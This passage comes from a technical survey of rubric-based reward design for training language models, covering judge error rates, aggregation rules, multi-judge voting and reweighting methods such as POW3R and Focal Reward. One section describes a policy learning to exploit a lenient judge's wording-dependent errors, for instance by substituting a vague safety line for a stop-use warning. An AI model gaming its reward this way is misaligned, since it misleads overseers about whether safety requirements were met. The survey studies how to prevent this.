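|---|---|---|
| Which response is better overall | 0.853 | 0.796–0.853 |
| Minimum credit for a necessary sentence | 0.760 | 0.679–0.780 |
| Whether the response meets a criterion | 0.719 | 0.591–0.735 |
| Whether a sentence is factually correct | 0.703 | 0.350–0.703 |
| Whether a sentence is necessary | 0.534 | 0.348–0.575 |

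All five judges did well at overall preferences, but they differed greatly in how well they checked facts. A judge that does well on a preference benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a rubric that penalizes false statements. The 40 answers came from the untrained policy, so the test doesn't cover the longer answers that training can produce.

### How one wrong verdict changes the reward

A judge can report a violation that isn't there (a false alarm) or overlook one that is. In a weighted sum, a false alarm lowers the score by only that requirement's weight. If the judge gives a false alarm on 5% of the requirements that a response meets, a perfect response scores 0.95 on average, however long the rubric is.

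Under a gate, a single false alarm on any essential requirement removes the whole reward. With k essential requirements and a false-alarm rate of e, and with independent errors, a perfect response is wrongly punished with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k

For e = 5%, this probability is 9.8% with the recall rubric's two essentials, 22.6% with five and 40.1% with ten. A ceiling applies just as often, but each mistake lowers the score less. Keeping the probability below 5% with five essentials requires a false-alarm rate of about 1%. An author can't tell from an accuracy figure like 95.0% whether a judge meets that standard, because the figure combines false alarms with overlooked violations.

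Overlooking a violation has the reverse effect. Notice A omits only the stop-use warning, so if the judge overlooks that omission, A earns 1.00 under every rule. If the judge wrongly marks the warning as missing from a perfect notice, that notice gets the same grades as a correctly judged A. The next table shows how these errors change the reward, and how often the judge would have to overlook the missing warning for A to earn more than B on average. It assumes no other errors.

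| Aggregation | Perfect notice after a false alarm on the warning | A if the judge overlooks the missing warning | A outscores B on average if the judge overlooks it more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 0.75 | 1.00 | 40% of the time |
| Ceiling of 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 62.5% of the time |
| Ceiling of 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 75% of the time |
| Gate | 0 | 1.00 | 85% of the time |

Under stricter scoring rules, good notices lose more points when the judge wrongly reports a violation, but the judge can also overlook more real violations before training favors the wrong notice. With a gate and an 18% chance that the judge overlooks the missing warning, A would average only 0.18. A lenient judge is therefore not a reason to prefer a plain weighted sum.

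The judge's error rate changes during training, although that calculation treats it as fixed. The policy writes many versions of A. One may omit the warning, while another asks customers to "take care with the product until your refund arrives", which a lenient judge might accept. If it does, the second version gets a higher reward, so training makes it more common and the judge overlooks more violations. Random errors mostly add noise, but the policy can learn to exploit errors that depend on wording, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge.

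### Separate calls

Judging each requirement in a separate call is the obvious remedy for errors caused by the list. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with judging the whole checklist at once, and also tested whether judges do better when they explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%.

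| Judge | Whole checklist | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, explanation first | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, explanation first | 70.4% | 82.2% |

Both changes helped, but the test probably exaggerates the benefit of separate calls. Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed when they saw the whole checklist, so the benchmark overrepresents cases that whole-checklist judging handles badly. In the easier part of the benchmark, the correct label was the verdict that the same four judges agreed on in separate calls, so those labels favor separate calls. People agreed with 85% of the 160 labels they checked.

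Judging each of the eight requirements in a separate call is expensive, because a group of sixteen recall notices would need 128 calls instead of 16. A compromise is to judge six requirements together and use separate calls only for the two essential ones, where a wrong verdict can trigger a ceiling or gate. This takes 48 calls.

### Repeated verdicts and second opinions

Repeating a call to a judge helps only if its errors are random. Yu and colleagues repeated identical calls to their judges and got the same verdict at least 98% of the time. A judge would usually make the same mistake again, so a second check should use a different model or at least a different prompt.

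How to combine the judges' opinions depends on whether false alarms or overlooked violations matter more. The table assumes five essential requirements, a 5% false-alarm rate, an 18% chance of overlooking a violation, and judges whose errors are independent.

| Rule for each essential requirement | Perfect response wrongly punished | Response with one essential failure accepted on that requirement |
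|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| A failure counts only if two judges report it | 1.2% | 32.8% |
| A pass counts only if two judges report it | 40.1% | 3.2% |
| Majority of three judges | 3.6% | 8.6% |

Requiring confirmation before applying a ceiling amounts to using the second rule. It almost eliminates wrongful penalties and adds little computation, because the second judge is needed only when the first reports an essential failure. But it lets through nearly twice as many real failures. If the judge is already too lenient, as in most of the evidence above, confirming only the failures makes that problem worse.

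A majority vote of three judges reduces both errors, but real judges tend to find the same cases difficult. In Pan and colleagues' tests against human labels, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, less often than the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, at 79.9%. Having two more models review the judges' explanations, and requiring them to agree, raised accuracy to 85.4%. During training, a similar review could be limited to disputed verdicts on essential requirements. If the reviewers still disagree, the system could leave that response out of the update.

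The judge's passing grades also need checking. For a requirement like the stop-use warning, the judge could be required to quote the sentence that meets it, and a program could confirm that the sentence appears in the notice. This would catch a judge that credits a warning the notice never gives. A second model would still have to decide whether a quote such as "take care with the product" tells customers to stop using it.

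## Importance weights and what the model can learn from: policy-aware rubric rewards

Even with an accurate judge, a requirement has no effect on a GRPO update if every response in the group gets the same verdict on it. All four recall notices give a contact number and keep to the word limit, so each earns 4 points for these two requirements:

| Answer | Points for the two requirements that all four meet | Points for the other six | Total | Difference from the average |
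|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 11 | 15 | +0.5 |
| B | 4 | 13 | 17 | +2.5 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 16 | +1.5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 10 | −4.5 |

Deleting both requirements, or giving the contact number a weight of 100, would not change the last column or the advantages. A requirement that every response misses also has no effect on the advantages. If no notice in a group told customers to stop using the product, the warning's weight could be 5 or 500 and the update would be the same.

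In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026), Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI measured how common this is. They sampled groups of responses from two models on 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some about images. Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every response in a group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. These silent criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories. Experts' weights were almost unrelated to how much the responses differed on each criterion, and about half of the criteria with the highest weights were silent.

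### How POW3R moves the weight

The POW3R reward multiplies each importance weight by a factor that changes during training. The original weights still define quality during testing.

Every factor starts at 1. After the policy has answered a prompt, a program takes the share p of the responses that met each criterion and calculates how much the verdicts varied:

s = √(p(1 − p))

This is 0 when all the responses get the same verdict and 0.5 when half of them meet the criterion. The program compares s with s̄, its weighted average over the criterion's category (such as truthfulness or style), and sets a target for the factor:

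target = 0.5 + 0.5 × s / s̄, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5

The factor then moves a fifth of the way towards the target. With α for the factor, w for the importance weight and c for the verdict, the score for a category is

(w₁α₁c₁ + … + wₙαₙcₙ) / (w₁α₁ + … + wₙαₙ)

and the reward is the plain average of the category scores.

The next table shows the advantages of the recall notices, first with all eight requirements in one category and then with the requirements split into safety, help and presentation. It assumes that the policy keeps writing the same four notices until the factors stop changing.

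| Answer | One category, fixed weights | One category, POW3R | Three categories, fixed weights | Three categories, POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.19 | +0.12 | +1.41 | +1.64 |
| B | +0.93 | +0.95 | 0 | −0.02 |
| C | +0.56 | +0.59 | 0 | −0.77 |
| D | −1.67 | −1.66 | −1.41 | −0.85 |

With one category, POW3R widens the spread of the rewards by 10% but hardly changes the advantages. Moving weight from criteria that don't separate the responses to those that do multiplies the gaps between responses by roughly the same factor, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Tyagi and colleagues cite a 25% to 37% wider spread as evidence that POW3R gives a clearer signal, but that figure overstates the effect on training. The update changes only when weight moves between criteria that both separate the responses, or when the criteria that separate them gain more in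 one category than in another.

With three categories, the notice without a safety warning ranks first even before any factor changes, because safety counts for only a third of the reward, down from half the points in the original rubric. POW3R then shifts weight within the help category from the contact number to the refund instructions, which C lacks. The method uses the experts' weights only within a category. In the team's image dataset, only 2.8% of the criteria concern style, and they have the lowest average weight, but style counts as much as truthfulness in any rubric that includes a style criterion.

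### What POW3R gained

The team trained three small models on 8,000 image tasks and three on English HealthBench conversations, using GRPO with groups of 16. GPT-5.4-nano judged one criterion per call during training, and the more accurate GPT-5.4-mini judged the test responses. The table shows the average rubric score on the test prompts, from three runs for each reward. Scores for the image tasks use the original importance weights, and those for HealthBench use its official scoring.

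| Policy | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (images) | 42.6 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (images) | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B (images) | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (medicine) | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (medicine) | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
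| Gemma 3 4B (medicine) | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R scored highest with all six models, beating the weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Almost half of that lead came from giving the categories equal weight, and the changing factors added 0.8 to 2.2 points. On the image tasks, POW3R also led to the most responses that met every required criterion. On the medical tasks, it did so with only one of the three models, and the differences for the other two were at most 0.2 points.

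Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R learns 2.5 to 4 times faster. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it reached a validation score of 46 by step 83, while the weighted sum took 249 steps and the equal-category reward took 332. This early lead is hard to explain from the published method. A prompt's factors change only after the policy has answered it, and with the published batch settings, 83 steps cover at most 2,656 of the 8,000 training prompts, so no prompt should have been repeated. The factors used in those steps should therefore all have been 1, making POW3R identical to the equal-category reward. Either the code updates the factors differently or something else, such as variation between runs, caused the early gap.

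### Focal Reward: more weight where scores are low

POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, while *Focal Reward*, from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives more weight to those on which even the best responses score badly. Neither changes the rubric or the judge.

The judge compares the responses in a group two at a time and scores each criterion from 0 to 10. A response's reward is its total over these comparisons, with 2 points for a clear win, 1 for a narrow one and the same amounts subtracted for losses. After a first calculation with the starting weights, a program estimates how fully the group already satisfies each criterion. This saturation, P, is the average score on the criterion divided by 10, with high-reward responses counting more. The new weight is

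w × (1 − P)²

and the program rescales the weights so that their total stays the same (it also adds a tiny constant to 1 − P). A criterion with a saturation of 0.5 keeps 25 times as large a share of its starting weight as one with a saturation of 0.9. The program then recalculates the rewards from the same scores, so the method needs no extra judging.

The team trained three Qwen models with groups of eight and averaged their results over six benchmarks:

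| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto for breaking a hard rule | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Importance weights from GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

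The starting weights made little difference, because the two versions ended with similar weights. GPT-4o had put about 30% of the weight on the 20% of criteria with the least room for improvement, and Focal Reward cut this to about 6%. The weights had to keep changing as the policy improved. When the team calculated them once and then froze them, the average on the four general benchmarks was 46.0, no better than the 46.1 for equal weights.

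The gains were largest on the hard criteria that the method targets. On criteria that the untrained model scored below 5, the pass rate was 5 to 10 points higher than with fixed weights, while on easy criteria it changed by less than a point. Responses were 17% to 32% shorter than with fixed weights but still at least twice as long as the untrained model's.

### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight is the number in the rubric. Its effective weight, the influence it has on the comparison between responses, also depends on the verdicts. If we ignore the judge's random errors, a criterion's contribution to the spread of rewards in a group is

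w × gain × √(p(1 − p))

Fan and colleagues' gain measures how far apart the judge scores responses that meet the criterion and those that don't. If the stop-use warning has a weight of 5 and a gain of 0.6, and one notice in sixteen includes it, it contributes 0.73. Refund instructions with a weight of 3, a gain of 1 and a pass rate of one half contribute 1.5, about twice as much.

Uneven gains are a bigger problem when the reward uses the judge's confidence instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Fan and colleagues score each criterion by the logarithm of the ratio between the judge's probabilities of "yes" and "no", a score with no upper limit. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain on this scale was 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with the same weight can contribute very different amounts to the reward.

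The team divides the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts, which are the number of extra criteria the better response meets, the effect of uneven gains across criteria, and the judge's remaining errors. The judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when uneven gains favoured the better response and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Giving every criterion the same gain lowered accuracy, as an earlier section described, so the team limits how much any one score can contribute.

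Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, sorts all the scores in a group and divides them into a low cluster and a high cluster. It chooses the division that keeps scores closest to the median of their cluster. The two medians become limits, and any score outside them moves to the nearest limit. In this invented example, the first notice meets two of three equally weighted requirements and the second meets only the third:

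| Notice | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Requirement 3 | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | −6 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Second | −4 | −4 | 15 | 2.33 | −1.33 |

The second notice comes out ahead because the judge is very confident about one requirement. The medians are −4 and 4, and clipping to that range restores the correct order.

Clipping also reduces a kind of noise that yes-or-no verdicts avoid. When two responses both fail a criterion, the judge may be more confident about one failure than the other. In one of the team's examples, two responses that failed the same criterion scored −6.25 and −4.125 on it, and the difference was enough to reverse their ranking. Clipping raised both scores to −3.75, so the criterion no longer affected the ranking.

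With Mistral-7B as the judge, clipping raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 16.1% on a harder one. A better judge, Qwen3.6-27B, helped much more, raising these shares to 84.9% and 37.0% without clipping and to 85.4% and 42.1% with it. The team then used the better judge to train a small model to write, with three runs per reward. The model's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with unclipped scores, 48.5 with the judge's probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. The team did not train with yes-or-no verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether clipped confidence scores beat the ordinary checklist reward.

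### Weights set by difficulty

A benchmark can also weight its checks by how often models fail them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 combinations of AI models and agent software on 12 tasks, such as repairing a database cluster. With p for the share of all recorded attempts that passed a check, the check's weight is

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

The score of an attempt that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest can fall from 0.875 to about 0.53. This weighting separates strong agents from weak ones, which is useful in a benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much a failure matters. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. Checks with those pass rates would get weights of 0.19 and 0.71, so cleaning up would count almost four times as much as the repair.

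If the pass rates came from the four recall notices, the heading and the stop-use warning would each have a weight of 0.6, because each appears in two of the four notices. A would score 0.79, C and D 0.66, and B 0.54, which is the same order that a simple count gives. The weights also depend on which models were tested. Gao and colleagues froze them after the first set of results so that adding new models would not change old scores.

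A training reward can also account for difficulty. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a statistical model used for exams. A network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the quality level that best explains all of a response's verdicts. Surprising verdicts, such as passing a hard criterion or failing an easy one, change this estimate most. Across four datasets, the share of criteria met by Qwen3.5-4B was 1.7 points higher than with the ordinary weighted reward. On hard criteria in medicine and science, it was 2.8 to 5.6 points higher. Each result comes from a single training run.

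This reward leaves out importance weights. It also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which doesn't fit notice A, a well-made letter that is unsafe to send.

### An essential requirement that every response fails

If training shifts weight towards what the policy can learn now, it may neglect an essential requirement that the policy always fails. Groups of responses that fail completely seem to be rare. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that among groups whose responses all tied, 95.5% scored at least 0.8 and 2.2% scored 0.2 or less. But every response in a group can score above 0.8 and still miss the same essential item, and Tyagi and colleagues found that 20% to 33% of individual criteria went unmet in every response.

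If every response gets the same verdict on a requirement, its weight has no effect, so lowering it does no harm. The weight matters when a response first meets the requirement, or when one fails a requirement that the policy used to meet every time. The next table compares the stop-use warning (weight 5) with refund instructions (weight 3) in a group of eight where half the notices explain the refund. Each figure is the warning's weight divided by the refund instructions' weight, so a figure below 1 means that including the warning earns less than including the refund instructions.

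| Weighting | One notice in eight includes the warning | Seven in eight include it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed importance weights | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| POW3R | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Focal Reward | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| InfraBench's difficulty weights | 1.6 | 0.38 |

For POW3R, the table assumes that these two requirements form a category and that earlier groups had either always missed or always included the warning until the factors reached their limits. For Focal Reward, it assumes that scores are 0 or 10 and that all eight notices count equally.

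Tyagi and colleagues answer the objection with the lower limit of 0.67, which keeps some weight on every criterion. But the upper limit is 2.24 times as high, so the limits can reverse the order of any two requirements in the same category if the ratio of their weights is below 2.24. The first notice with a warning could then rank below one with refund instructions instead. The factor recovers only slowly in later passes. The warning would stay ahead here if the limits differed by a factor of less than 1.67.

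Focal Reward handles the first success much better, since an unmet criterion gains weight. Its scores from 0 to 10 also help, because a vague warning can score 3 where a missing one scores 0, so the policy can make progress before any notice fully succeeds. Its weakness is in the last column, where nearly every notice includes the warning and leaving it out lowers the reward about a tenth as much as leaving out the refund instructions. Pass rates on easy criteria fell by at most 0.4 points, which gives no sign of widespread forgetting, but those are averages, and an essential criterion could have fallen further. The method also relies on well-calibrated scores. If the judge gave every response 2 points less on one criterion, no comparison between responses would change, but that criterion would gain weight.

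Clipping doesn't particularly help with a requirement that every response fails, and difficulty weights give it the most weight regardless of its importance. Fixing the weights of essential requirements and letting only the others change could avoid the problem. A gate would also rank any notice with all the essentials above those without, whatever the weights, but groups in which every notice failed would provide no training signal. If the policy never writes anything resembling a stop-use warning, it won't learn to under any choice of weights and would need examples of notices that include one.
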